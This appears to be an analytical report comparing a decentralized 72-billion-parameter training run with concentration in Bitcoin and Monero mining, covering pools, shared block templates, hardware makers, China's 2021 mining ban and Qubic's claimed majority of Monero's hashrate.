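(4.8 × 10²³) / (7.9 × 10⁶ seconds × 16.9 × 8 chips) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

for each chip. A B200 can reach about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ at the usual precision, so the chips achieved roughly a fifth of their top speed. In the European Commission's example of H100 training, the chips reached about half. Some peers may have finished their steps early and waited for the round to end.

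To exchange their work in 70 seconds, the peers would have needed to download at about 4.3 gigabits per second, far above the stated limit of 500 megabits per second. Lidin and colleagues cite an earlier test, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 15 peers, in which communication took 12 seconds under the same limits. If that test used the same compression, the downloads alone should have taken about 49 seconds. Both results are good evidence for training between well-connected servers, but not for training over ordinary household internet connections.

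### How good the model was

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models from conventional clusters and two from decentralized runs with approved participants. Llama 2 70B is Meta's model from July 2023. K2, which is unrelated to the later Kimi K2, comes from LLM360, a project that publishes its models with their training data and code. The scores are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly without worked examples in the prompt.

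| | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B | K2 | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 70 billion | 65 billion | 10 billion | 40 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 | 24.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
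| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 71.8 | 55.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 43.8 | 35.2 |

Covenant-72B easily beat the other two decentralized models. Consilience used more than half as much compute as Covenant-72B did, but scored no better on MMLU than the 25% expected from random guessing among four choices. Compared with the conventional models, Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and Llama 2 70B on two, and it used less compute than either.

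Its lead on MMLU came from a short final phase, in which Covenant AI trained it on 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, including instructions, code and mathematics. This raised its score from 62.5% to 67.1%. Before that, it was behind both K2 and Llama 2 70B. As Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, the models differ in data and recipe as well as in training method, so the table can't show how much decentralization alone affected the scores. It does suggest that any loss was small enough for good data to outweigh.

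After further training for conversation, Covenant-72B again had mixed results against the chat versions of the two conventional models, K2 and Llama 2 70B. It scored 65% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 46% for K2 and 41% for Llama 2 70B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 64%, above Llama 2 70B's 52% but below K2's 79%.

Comparing Covenant-72B with models trained on similar compute is a fair way to judge the training method, but it shows little about how far the model is from the frontier. Llama 2 70B was more than two and a half years old when Covenant AI published its results, and even in 2023 it was behind GPT-4, for which OpenAI had reported 86% on MMLU that March. Clark writes that people would have been pleased to use a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, and calls the run mostly a demonstration that the approach can produce models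 of "vague utility". The run was still a large advance for open networks, with about eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1 and no approved list of participants.

### Who could take part and who stayed in charge

Anyone could join, but only with suitable hardware. A server with eight B200s sold for roughly half a million dollars in 2025 and draws about 14 kilowatts, more than most homes could spare. Participants could also rent one. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, a server would cost

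8 × $4 × 24 × 91 ≈ $70,000

for the whole run. A hobbyist with a gaming computer had no way to contribute. The participants were probably companies or professional operators with machines in data centres, attracted by the tokens.

Covenant AI also made the important decisions about training. It chose the model's design and the data, and stored the prepared text for peers to download. Fewer peers took part than it had planned for, so it stretched the learning-rate schedule partway through. When progress stalled later, it reduced the size of the outer updates. It also trained the model for conversation on its own, outside the network. Peers could have ignored its instructions, but their copies of the model would then have drifted from the validator's, and their pay would have fallen.

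Bittensor allows a subnet to have several validators, but in the version of Gauntlet that Lidin and colleagues described in 2025, the validator with the largest stake decided whose work to merge into the model and supplied newcomers with saved copies of it. The researchers chose this design for simplicity and said later versions could spread these tasks among several validators.

Each peer uploaded every pseudo-gradient to its own storage account at Cloudflare, an American internet company, and the validator and the other peers downloaded it from there. Participants didn't have to connect directly to one another, and every upload had a reliable time stamp, but the run could continue only as long as Cloudflare served the accounts. The scores and payments also depended on the Bittensor blockchain and the people who administer it. A few weeks later, Covenant AI publicly quarreled with the network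 about the power those people held over the subnets.

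## Why Bitcoin mining concentrated

Gauntlet paid extra to peers who put a lot of hardware in one place. Bitcoin pays only in proportion to hashrate, but a fairly small number of large companies still ended up doing most of the mining, mainly because some miners pay much less per guess than others.

### How cost differences shape the market

Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin*, explain this with a simple model. Miners compete for a prize that stays the same however many machines take part, and the model sets it at 1. Miner i buys an amount q_i of computing power at a cost of c_i per unit and receives the share

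x_i = q_i / Q

where Q is everyone's computing power added together.

Every new machine reduces the income of all the existing ones, including those its buyer already owns. A miner with a large share therefore gains less from expanding than a smaller one does. If all miners have the same costs, this keeps mining dispersed, and n miners each end up with 1/n of the total.

When costs differ, each miner keeps buying until another unit of power would bring in no more than it costs. The extra income from one more unit is (1 − x_i) / Q. Setting this equal to c_i, and writing c* for 1/Q, gives each miner's share:

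x_i = max(1 − c_i / c*, 0)

Anyone whose cost is c* or higher stays out because they would gain nothing by mining. Since the miners' shares must add up to 1, their costs jointly determine c*.

Take two miners with a cost of 1.0 and ten others with a higher cost, c. The shares add up to 1 when

2 × (1 − 1/c*) + 10 × (1 − c/c*) = 1

which gives c* = (2 + 10c) / 11. The two cheap miners have no other advantage, but they become the large ones:

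| Cost of the other ten | c* | Share of each cheap miner | Share of each of the ten | Share of the cheap pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.09 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 17% |
| 1.3 | 1.36 | 26.7% | 4.7% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 1.55 | 35.3% | 2.9% | 71% |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 50% | 0% | 100% |

If the ten pay 30% more, the cheap pair's share triples to over half. If the ten pay twice as much, they stop mining. Profits are more unequal than shares because, in this model, a miner's profit is the square of its share. In the second row, each cheap miner has under six times the share of one of the ten but makes about 33 times the profit.

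Arnosti and Weinberg use the formula to show that a miner whose costs are, for example, 20% below those of a competitor who still finds mining worthwhile must hold at least 20% of all computing power. A miner drops out once its cheaper rivals' percentage cost advantages over it add up to 100. A miner facing three rivals who are 20% cheaper and five who are 10% cheaper therefore stays out, because the sum is 110.

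In the model, a higher bitcoin price makes the prize larger and brings in more machines, but it doesn't change these shares.

Real costs differ enough for this to matter. In 2018, according to Arnosti and Weinberg, a leading machine cost about $2,000, and the electricity to run it for a year in an average American home cost about another $2,000. A company that paid the same for the machine but a quarter as much for electricity would have spent about $2,500, compared with about $4,000 for the home miner. The home miner's costs would have been 1.6 times the company's, which falls between the last two rows of the table.

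The gap has since become too wide for most homes. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), a survey of 49 mining firms, found a median electricity price of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. It put the industry's average efficiency in June 2024 at 28.2 joules per trillion guesses. At that efficiency, making 10¹⁵ guesses per second for a day takes

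1,000 × 28.2 watts × 24 hours ≈ 677 kilowatt-hours

which costs about $30 at 4.5 cents and $115 at 17 cents, roughly what American households pay. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* put the income from this amount of mining at $41 a day in early October 2026. The household would lose money before it had paid anything for the hardware, even if its machine were twice as efficient as the average.

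### Economies of scale

Miners can also gain an advantage from size itself. The discussion so far has assumed that a miner's cost per unit is the same at any size, but large miners get discounts on bulk orders and pay less per machine for housing and cooling. They also have a slight advantage under Bitcoin's own rules. When two miners find blocks at almost the same moment, the network eventually keeps only one, and a large miner is more likely to find the next block and so have its own block kept.

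Arnosti and Weinberg represent these advantages by making rewards proportional to q_i^α, with α slightly above 1. Every miner who takes part must then hold at least 1 − 1/α of the total, so there is room for no more than

α / (α − 1)

miners, even if they all pay the same prices. For α = 1.05, the limit is 21 miners, and for α = 1.1 it is 11. These are small advantages. With α = 1.05, a miner who wants to double its effective power has to spend about 94% more instead of 100% more. Economies of scale can also protect established miners from a newcomer with lower costs, because the newcomer would have to start at a large size to make a profit.

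A cryptocurrency could try to offset this by paying large miners proportionally less. Arnosti and Weinberg point out that this is hard to do in an open network, since a large miner can split its hardware among several false identities and collect the rewards meant for small miners.

Taken literally, the model predicts only a handful of miners, but the industry has had many thousands, most of them tiny. One reason is probably that a miner cannot keep expanding on cheap electricity, because a hydroelectric dam or gas field can power only so many machines. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 47% of firms rated the lack of places to install machines as at least a high constraint on their growth. The price of bitcoin also varies so much that mining can be profitable for small owners in some years and not in others. The model is more useful for explaining why small miners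 hold so little of the total than for predicting how many of them there are.

### Pools as insurance

A small miner's income is also extremely irregular. The whole network made about 960 × 10¹⁸ guesses per second in October 2026. A fairly modern machine makes about 200 × 10¹², or one in every 4.8 million. With a new block every ten minutes, its owner would wait on average

4.8 million × 10 minutes ≈ 91 years

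for a reward worth about $270,000. In a mining pool, the same machine would earn about $8 a day.

The pool's operator sends each miner a block to work on. Miners return guesses that miss Bitcoin's real target but meet a much easier one, which shows how much work they are doing. When somebody finds a valid block, the reward goes to the pool, and the operator pays everyone in proportion to their work. *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2021) describes this as miners insuring one another. Large companies want this insurance too. Fortune's *Bitcoin mining giant Foundry adds new pool for privacy focused Zcash* (2026) reports that Foundry, the largest Bitcoin pool, gives mining companies predictable cash flow and helps them with financial services.

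Insurance favours large pools. Several of them, including AntPool, pay a fixed amount for each unit of work whether or not the pool finds any blocks, so the operator carries the risk. A pool with a quarter of the hashrate finds about 36 blocks a day, and good and bad luck mostly cancel out. A pool with 1% goes a whole day without a block about one day in four:

0.99¹⁴⁴ ≈ 24%

It therefore needs larger reserves, relative to its income, to make the same promise.

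Concentration does not have to end with a single pool. In a theory that Makarov and Schoar discuss, the economists Cong, He and Li argue that miners can spread their machines over several pools and that large pools charge higher fees, which slows their growth. The theory fits the record fairly well, since several pools have led the market at different times but none has taken it over.

### Who chooses the contents of blocks

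When people call Bitcoin mining concentrated, they may mean that a few pools choose what goes into blocks, a few owners hold the machines, a few companies make them, or a few countries host them. Each kind of concentration gives power to a different group, and a high level of one does not imply a high level of the others.

A pool operator chooses which transactions go into a block and sends miners a template to work on. The operator could therefore exclude someone's payments. With enough hashrate, it could also undo recent payments by building its own version of the record faster than everyone else. In *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, b10c (2025) estimates that a pool with 40% of the hashrate has about an even chance of outpacing all the others for six blocks.

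b10c, a developer who monitors the Bitcoin network, counted blocks by the name tags that pools leave in them. In May 2017, the two largest pools had less than 30% of the hashrate and the six largest less than 65%. By December 2023 the two largest had over 55% and the six largest 90%. Foundry mined its first blocks at the end of 2020, was the largest pool a year later, and by January 2023 had 30% of the hashrate.

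| Pool | April 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 30% | 31.6% | 26.6% |
| AntPool | 19% | 15.3% | 21.0% |
| F2Pool | 10% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| ViaBTC | 14.5% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| SpiderPool | — | 10.7% | 7.0% |

The 2026 figures are from Hashrate Index. Each covers only about a week of blocks, so chance alone can move a large pool's share by a percentage point or two.

Name tags can mislead, because a small pool may put its own name on a template that another pool prepared. *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (b10c, 2024) looked for such cases in about 690,000 sets of instructions that pools sent to miners between June and September 2024. The instructions contain a dozen or so hashes in place of a list of the block's transactions. Each hash summarises a group of transactions, and the groups double in size from one hash to the next. If the hashes from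 two pools match, the pools have chosen the same transactions in the same order. b10c gave the most weight to the hashes that cover the largest groups.

AntPool matched Poolin at 99% and BTC.com at 98%, while two pools that seemed to be independent matched at 1%. Braiins matched AntPool at 32%, more than chance would explain. In the last month of the study, AntPool's name was on 24.8% of blocks, and the nine pools that b10c linked in some way had 37.6% together. AntPool, Poolin and BTC.com had 26% between them, so most of the difference came from pools with partial or temporary links. b10c warned that nobody had proved that one entity was behind all nine.

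Shared mistakes later strengthened the evidence for this link. *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* (b10c, 2025) reports that on 1 March 2025 AntPool, Braiins, Poolin, Binance Pool and Ultimus told their miners to work on the same faulty block, which would have created more coins than the rules allow. The miners wasted about 35 seconds. Some or all of these pools had made similar mistakes together three times the previous December. b10c took this as confirmation that the same entity operated them. Separate companies that bought their templates from one supplier would probably have made the same mistakes, so the incidents are better evidence of a shared template supplier than of a shared owner.

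mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* lists eleven pools in the group and says that all have some business relationship with AntPool or its owner, Bitmain. Five of them besides AntPool appear under their own names in Hashrate Index's October 2026 figures. Adding them raises AntPool's share from 21% to about 32%, which puts it ahead of Foundry. It also changes the overall picture. The six largest pools by name tag mined 85% of that week's blocks, but if the group counts as one producer, six producers mined about 95%. b10c had arrived at a similar figure in April 2025.

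A single party may control less than the full 32%. In August 2026, SpiderPool found two competing blocks at nearly the same moment, and the pools in AntPool's group did not all build on the same one. b10c (2026), in *SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853*, still treats the pools as a group and suspects that Poolin got its block template from a different computer connected to AntPool's.

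### Whether miners can simply leave

A common reply is that these figures overstate the operators' power because pools do not own the machines. A miner can change pools by entering another server's address, so an operator who cheated or censored would soon have little hashrate left. Makarov and Schoar, following Cong, He and Li, similarly write that an operator's power depends on how easily miners can move, which depends on how large the miners are.

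The history of the pools partly supports this reply. Foundry grew from nothing to 30% in just over two years, which was possible only because a large share of the world's miners were free to choose a new pool. AntPool and F2Pool each gained about five percentage points between May and October 2026. Pools acting alone have also failed to block payments. b10c found that F2Pool may have left out transactions from addresses under American sanctions, but the blocks that followed included them.

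The evidence on templates weakens the reply. A miner who leaves AntPool for Poolin keeps working on AntPool's templates. Pools can also change where they get their templates without their miners doing anything. On 23 August 2024, Binance Pool switched from SpiderPool's template to the one used by AntPool, Poolin and BTC.com. Because the instructions miners receive contain hashes instead of transactions, a miner would not normally know which transactions the operator had left out.

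Protos' *Troubling new Bitcoin research into Bitmain mining proxies* goes further and says that many miners rarely if ever switch away from templates led by Bitmain. But b10c's data cover pools, not individual miners, so they cannot show how often miners switch. Protos also says that Braiins, Ultimus, Binance Pool and SpiderPool match AntPool and its two closest partners at over 80%. In b10c's results, the scores above 80% were between Braiins and Ultimus and between SpiderPool and Binance Pool, while Braiins and AntPool scored only 32%.

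Miners' freedom to leave a pool probably protects them better against an operator who costs them money, for example by underpaying them, than against one who quietly obeys a government order to exclude certain payments. Transaction fees made up less than 1% of the average block's reward in October 2026, so leaving out a few payments would cost miners almost nothing. Some pools let miners build their own templates, which would remove the operator's power over what blocks contain. The best known of these, OCEAN, had under 1% of the hashrate in April 2025 and 2.9% in October 2026.

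### Who owns the machines

Ownership is harder to measure than pool size. Makarov and Schoar traced it by following payments on Bitcoin's public record from most of the large pools to the miners who worked for them. By the end of 2020, they accounted for close to 90% of what these pools earned. The top tenth of miners held 90% of the capacity, and the top thousandth, about 50 miners, held close to half. Allowing for the pools they could not trace, Makarov and Schoar estimated that the 55 to 60 largest miners controlled at least half of total capacity.

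The true number of owners could be smaller. About half of the traced rewards went to miners' addresses at cryptocurrency exchanges. Makarov and Schoar had to count each of these addresses as a separate miner, although one company may use many. This may partly explain why a 2017 study by Hileman and Rauchs, which Arnosti and Weinberg cite, attributed over half of the world's mining power to eleven organisations.

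The concentration of ownership also varied with the price of bitcoin. At the beginning of 2018, after a steep rise in the price, it took as many as 250 miners to make up half of the capacity. By the end of 2020 it took fewer than 50. Concentration rose when the price fell and after each halving of the block reward. Makarov and Schoar infer that the large miners mostly stayed while small ones entered and left.

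Arnosti and Weinberg's model would not predict this, because miners' shares in the model do not depend on the value of the prize. But the model has miners decide what to buy only once. Real miners who already own machines will keep them running as long as the income covers the electricity, so when the price of bitcoin drops, those with expensive electricity shut down first. Bad years thus remove small miners, and some of them return in good years.

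More recent figures are less exact but suggest a similar level of concentration. The 49 firms in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey supplied 48% of the network's hashrate, and they were not necessarily the 49 largest. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reported that publicly listed companies mined over 32% of all new bitcoin. Listed companies publish accounts and usually name their sites, so a government that wanted to regulate them could easily find them.

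### Who makes the machines

Hardware supply is the most concentrated part of the industry. Early miners used ordinary processors and then graphics cards, which anyone could buy in a shop and use for something else. ASICs, chips built only for mining, are so much more efficient that they replaced both in Bitcoin mining. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, Bitmain had made 82% of the ASICs in use, and Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan together had made over 99%. The firms surveyed were mostly North American, so shares elsewhere may differ.

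Bitmain, which makes most of the machines, also owns AntPool and so supplies the templates for up to a third of the blocks. It seems to have less control over machines it has already sold. Only 44% of the firmware (the software built into a machine) in the survey came from manufacturers. The rest came mostly from other companies or the miners' own engineers, so Bitmain could not easily change how all of its machines behave by issuing an update. A manufacturer has more influence over who gets the next generation of machines, and miners who cannot buy them fall behind on costs within a few years.

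### Where the machines were before 2021

Bitcoin miners go where electricity is cheap, and for most of the 2010s that was China. In *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, Rauchs (2021) used the internet addresses of miners connecting to four mining pools, which had about 37% of the world's hashrate, to estimate that China's share of mining was 75.5% in September 2019. Makarov and Schoar looked at where miners sold their coins, assuming that most used an exchange in their own region. They estimated that China had between 60% and 80% of mining capacity from 2015 to mid-2017, and a majority until April 2020.

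Makarov and Schoar checked their method against a power cut in Xinjiang, a coal-rich region in north-western China. In April 2021, the authorities there cut off electricity for more than two days after a coal-mining disaster. Bitcoin miners who stopped working at that moment had to be in Xinjiang, and they had been selling their coins where Makarov and Schoar expected.

Many Chinese miners already moved their machines every year from Xinjiang to Sichuan, in the south-west, for the rainy season, when hydroelectric power there was plentiful and cheap. Over the 2020 season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61%, and Xinjiang's fell from 55% to under 10%.

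| Country | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% (reported) | 21.1% | 14% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | — |
| Russia | — | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 15.5% |

The figures up to January 2022 come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and the last column from Hashrate Index, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. China's share was falling well before the government acted. For early 2026, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) gives 37.5% for the United States and 16.4% for Russia. The Cambridge survey of 49 firms found an American share of 75.4% of the hashrate it covered, but the centre says this is too high because so many American firms answered.

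### What happened when China banned mining

In June 2021, the Chinese government shut down Bitcoin mining across the country, citing financial stability and the need to save energy. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the world's hashrate fell to 57 × 10¹⁸ guesses per second on 27 June, about 70% below its normal level before the ban.

A fall of 70% is more than one would expect if China had 46% of the hashrate. The figure for a single day is unreliable, because researchers infer the hashrate from how quickly blocks appear. China's real share may also have been higher than the pools' data suggested, because the rainy season was starting in Sichuan and some miners hid their location even before the ban. In either case, most of the Chinese machines must have stopped, because the network would not have slowed so much if miners had only disguised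 their location and kept mining.

Recovery took about six months. On 21 December the hashrate was back at 194 × 10¹⁸, close to its level before the ban, and by February 2022 it had reached a record of 248 × 10¹⁸. Bitcoin's own rules helped, because within weeks the software had made the guessing easier and the remaining miners were sharing the usual number of coins. If the hashrate had stayed at its lowest point, each machine still running would have earned

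194 / 57 ≈ 3.4

times as many coins as before. Owners outside China therefore had a strong reason to keep old machines running and install new ones, and Chinese owners had a reason to ship theirs abroad.

The United States gained the most. Its hashrate grew from 26 × 10¹⁸ hashes per second in June 2021 to 71 × 10¹⁸ the following January, with over half of it in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky. American mining had been growing quickly before the ban, so not all of the increase came from machines moved from China. Mining pools also shifted toward the United States. Chinese companies had led the pool business for more than a decade, and Fortune credits the ban with giving Foundry, an American company, an opportunity.

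Kazakhstan was the other early winner, but its short boom peaked in October 2021. The electricity grid then began to fail under the strain, and the internet was down for a week during the unrest of January 2022. The government raised taxes on miners and started to close unregistered sites. Within four months of the peak, Kazakhstan's hashrate was falling even as global hashrate set records.

### Mining that stayed in China

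For July and August 2021, the pools reported no mining in China. In September they reported 30 × 10¹⁸ guesses per second there, over a fifth of the world's total. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it more likely that many miners had never stopped, and had connected through foreign servers until they felt safe enough to use local ones. The same data placed 3% of the world's mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, although the centre knew of no significant mining in either country. The reported zero was therefore too low, but the drop in the world's hashrate shows that the shutdown was real.

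According to the centre, the miners who stayed switched to electricity from outside the public grid and spread their machines over small, scattered sites. This made them harder to find, but it presumably also raised their costs, since they gave up some of the economies of scale that had made Chinese mining so large.

Four years later, Chinese mining was growing again. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reports that individuals and companies were using cheap electricity and a data-centre building boom in some energy-rich provinces. Hashrate Index ranked China third in the world for Bitcoin mining in October 2025, with a 14% share. That month, TheEnergyMag wrote that, according to several sources in the hardware trade, mining machines were going to Xinjiang.

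Hardware sales suggest the same trend and do not rely on IP addresses. Spirkovski reports in *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* that China accounted for 2.8% of Canaan's revenue in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. Canaan is much smaller than Bitmain, so its sales indicate the trend but not the total.

China appears to have more hashrate now, over four years after it banned mining, than it had when mining was legal, even though its share of the world total has fallen. Based on Philpot's figures, the world total was about 1,070 × 10¹⁸ guesses per second in early 2026, and China's 14% of that is 150 × 10¹⁸. Before the ban, its 46% of a much smaller total came to less than 90 × 10¹⁸. Mining machines are far faster now, so the increase doesn't mean that China has more of them.

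It is unclear how much of this mining the authorities have failed to find and how much they have chosen to ignore. Spirkovski says Beijing is softening its attitude to digital assets, and a province with spare electricity may welcome miners who buy it. Mining on this scale is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that miners can hide from a determined government.

China's ban showed that a government can quickly stop most of a concentrated industry on its own territory. Chinese miners needed large supplies of electricity from a few provinces and could not hide their use of it. The ban also showed that one government can do little about the total amount of mining worldwide. Miners in other countries could still earn the reward, and each machine that kept running earned more.

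China acted alone when it banned mining, and no group of countries has tried a joint ban. The United States, Russia and China together had about 67% of the hashrate in October 2025, so a joint ban by those three could in principle reach that much of the industry. If they all shut mining down, each machine in the rest of the world would earn about three times as many coins.

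## Where mining resisted concentration

Bitcoin mining moved out of ordinary homes once specialized chips (ASICs) made home computers useless for it. The designers of some other cryptocurrencies tried to prevent this by using mining puzzles that such chips could not solve much better than hardware people already owned. Monero adopted a puzzle of this kind for ordinary processors in 2019, and Ethereum relied mostly on graphics cards from 2015 until it ended mining in 2022. Their mining hardware was probably more dispersed than Bitcoin's, but a few pools still produced most of Ethereum's blocks, and in 2025 an outside project took over about a quarter of Monero's mining.

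### How RandomX favours ordinary processors

Bitcoin's puzzle repeats one fixed calculation, so a chip maker can leave everything else off the chip. The resulting ASIC makes tens of thousands of times more guesses per unit of electricity than a home computer's processor. Monero's algorithm, RandomX, changes the calculation with every guess:

1. The miner's software turns the block and an arbitrary number into a short random program. It mixes whole-number arithmetic, decimal arithmetic and branches, where the program takes one of two paths.
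2. The processor runs the program. It reads from a table of about 2 gigabytes in ordinary memory and writes to a 2-megabyte work area that fits in the fast memory on the chip.
3. The result determines the next program. After eight programs, the software condenses the outcome into one number and compares it with the target.

A chip that mines well with RandomX needs flexible arithmetic units, fast memory and a way to handle branches, so it resembles an ordinary processor. RandomX's developers chose processors over graphics cards because more people have them, according to its design notes. Checking someone else's guess takes less memory than mining, only 256 mebibytes in the "light" mode described in RandomX's documentation.

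Monero's developers had already blocked one generation of ASICs by changing the algorithm. They made the change after Bitmain announced the Antminer X3, a machine for mining Monero, in March 2018. The hashrate then fell dramatically, according to TweakTown's *Monero hard fork successful, miners rejoice*. The fall suggests that ASICs were already doing much of the mining. RandomX followed at the end of November 2019, as FXStreet's *XMR/USD ignores the hard fork activated on Monero network* (2019) reported.

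RandomX resisted specialized mining hardware for about six years. Bitmain's first machine for it, the Antminer X5 of September 2023, used slightly more electricity per guess than a good desktop processor. CriptoNoticias quotes Riccardo Spagni, formerly Monero's lead developer, as saying that the X5 was just a board with several ordinary processors of an open-source design, not an ASIC. The Antminer X9, which Bitmain announced in January 2026, is a more serious threat. The table's figures come from CriptoNoticias for the X5, Kryptex's *Bitmain Antminer X9* for the X9 and Kryptex's *AMD Ryzen 9 9900X* for the desktop processor.

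| Machine | Guesses per second | Power | Joules per thousand guesses | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen 9 9900X (desktop processor) | 19,500 | 120 W | 6.15 | $470 |
| Antminer X5 (2023) | 212,000 | 1,350 W | 6.37 | — |
| Antminer X9 (2026) | 1,000,000 | 2,472 W | 2.47 | $5,600 |

The X9 is 2.5 times as efficient as the desktop processor and costs less than a quarter as much for the same speed. Monero's whole network made about 7.17 billion guesses per second in late October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026). Matching that would take about 370,000 of the desktop processors or 7,170 X9s. The X9s would cost

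7,170 × $5,600 ≈ $40 million

and draw about 18 megawatts, which a single industrial site could supply.

Monero's developers released a second version of RandomX in response on 25 March 2026, but it won't affect the X9 until the network adopts it. CoinPro's *Monero Under Pressure* quotes the analyst Hugo Quinteiro, who thinks the new version removes some unintended advantages of narrowly tuned hardware and that Bitmain will respond with new optimisations. If he is right, Monero's dispersal depends on developers continuing to change the rules and everyone else accepting each change.

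### What ordinary hardware leaves unequal

RandomX does not remove the advantage of cheaper electricity. The Ryzen processor uses 2.88 kilowatt-hours a day and earned about $0.58 a day by Kryptex's figures. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the American household price, electricity costs $0.49 a day and leaves a profit of $0.09. At the 4.5 cents that industrial Bitcoin miners typically pay, the profit is $0.45, five times as much. The household does cover its electricity costs, which it could not do by mining Bitcoin, and it may have bought the processor for other reasons. But a small fall in Monero's price would wipe out the household's profit while the industrial miner still made money.

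Some people mine with electricity and processors they don't pay for. *SoK* (2021), a survey of malware that mines cryptocurrency, explains that code hidden in a web page can use only the visitor's processor, which makes Monero the ideal coin for this kind of mining. This spreads mining over many machines, but one person controls them without their owners' knowledge.

Others rent computing power. MiningBoard's *xmr-stats.qubic.org* listed a rental price for RandomX computing about 3% above what the computing would earn, so someone with a motive other than profit could mine Monero at a small loss without owning machines. But the rental market is small. WhatToMine's *Bitmain Antminer X9* shows about 0.05 bitcoin of trade in RandomX computing on the rental market NiceHash. If that is one day's trade, it would pay for less than 2% of Monero's hashrate. An attacker would therefore have to win over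 people who already had machines.

It is hard to tell how dispersed Monero's miners are, because Monero hides the kind of pool payments that Makarov and Schoar followed to identify Bitcoin's large miners. WhatToMine lists 2,329 miners at one pool, c3pool, with an average hashrate equal to that of about nine Ryzen processors. That suggests many small operators, but a few could still be very large.

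### How Qubic attracted Monero's miners

In 2025 Qubic, a blockchain project led by Sergey Ivancheglo, offered Monero's miners more money. *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* (The Block, 2025) describes how miners connected their processors to Qubic, which used them to mine Monero and paid the miners in its own token, QUBIC. Qubic sold the Monero and used the proceeds to buy and destroy QUBIC tokens, which was meant to support the token's price.

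If a processor mines $1.00 of Monero and its owner receives $1.50 in QUBIC tokens, selling the Monero raises enough to buy back only two-thirds of those tokens. The other $0.50 has to come from people who buy QUBIC for their own reasons. In Arnosti and Weinberg's model of mining, a 50% bonus has the same effect as cutting a miner's costs by a third. Qubic advertised a larger bonus. A press release in The Defiant, *Qubic just mined Monero and redefined what proof of work can be*, put the daily profit from one processor at $3.13 through Qubic and $0.64 from mining Monero directly, though it also gave a smaller advantage of just over 50%.

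The Block reported that Qubic's share of Monero's hashrate rose from under 2% in mid-May to over 27% in July, which briefly made it the largest pool. Monero users then organised a boycott. DL News' *Monero miners lampoon Qubic’s thwarted 51% attack as publicity stunt* quoted an analyst who said Qubic was down to 10–15% by late July. But the boycott did not last. DL News reported that by mid-August public dashboards showed Qubic back up to about 35%, and the exchange Kraken had stopped accepting Monero deposits as a precaution.

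Around 12 August, Qubic announced that it controlled more than 51% of Monero's hashrate. ChainCatcher's *Qubic Releases Monero 51% Attack Experiment Report* relays Qubic's claim that it mined 80% of all blocks within two hours. A majority would have let Qubic reject everyone else's blocks indefinitely.

### What the measurements found

*Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) is the best test of this claim. It covers about eleven weeks, up to 17 October 2025. Monero blocks do not record who mined them, so Lee and Kim first had to work out which were Qubic's. They collected blocks from public Monero computers and later from one of their own, including orphans (valid blocks excluded from the record because a competing block was accepted instead). They also recorded the instructions that Qubic's pool sent to its miners, and obtained a list of its blocks from Monero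 users who had been monitoring Qubic's network.

Qubic's blocks had a recognisable pattern in a field that miners can fill freely. Lee and Kim used it to label 13,000 blocks, of which 12,989 were also on the users' list. The list added 782 blocks that the pattern had missed, so Lee and Kim attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, or 23.4%. Outsiders could check the labels afterwards, because every week Qubic published the previous week's view keys, which reveal who received a block's reward.

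Qubic's share came close to 50% or passed it in a few separate hours, but it never reached 51% over a whole day or week. Hourly figures can be misleading because Monero produces only about 30 blocks an hour. A miner with 35% of the hashrate would find at least half of them in about one hour out of fifteen by luck alone.

Deshe, in *The Qubic Minority Report*, reached a similar conclusion about the day of the announcement. In the 24 hours to midday on 12 August, Qubic mined 250 of the 699 blocks in Monero's record, or 36%. Deshe estimated that it had at least 28% of the hashrate and considered a majority implausible. The Qubic community had paid for this analysis, which makes its finding against Qubic's claim more convincing.

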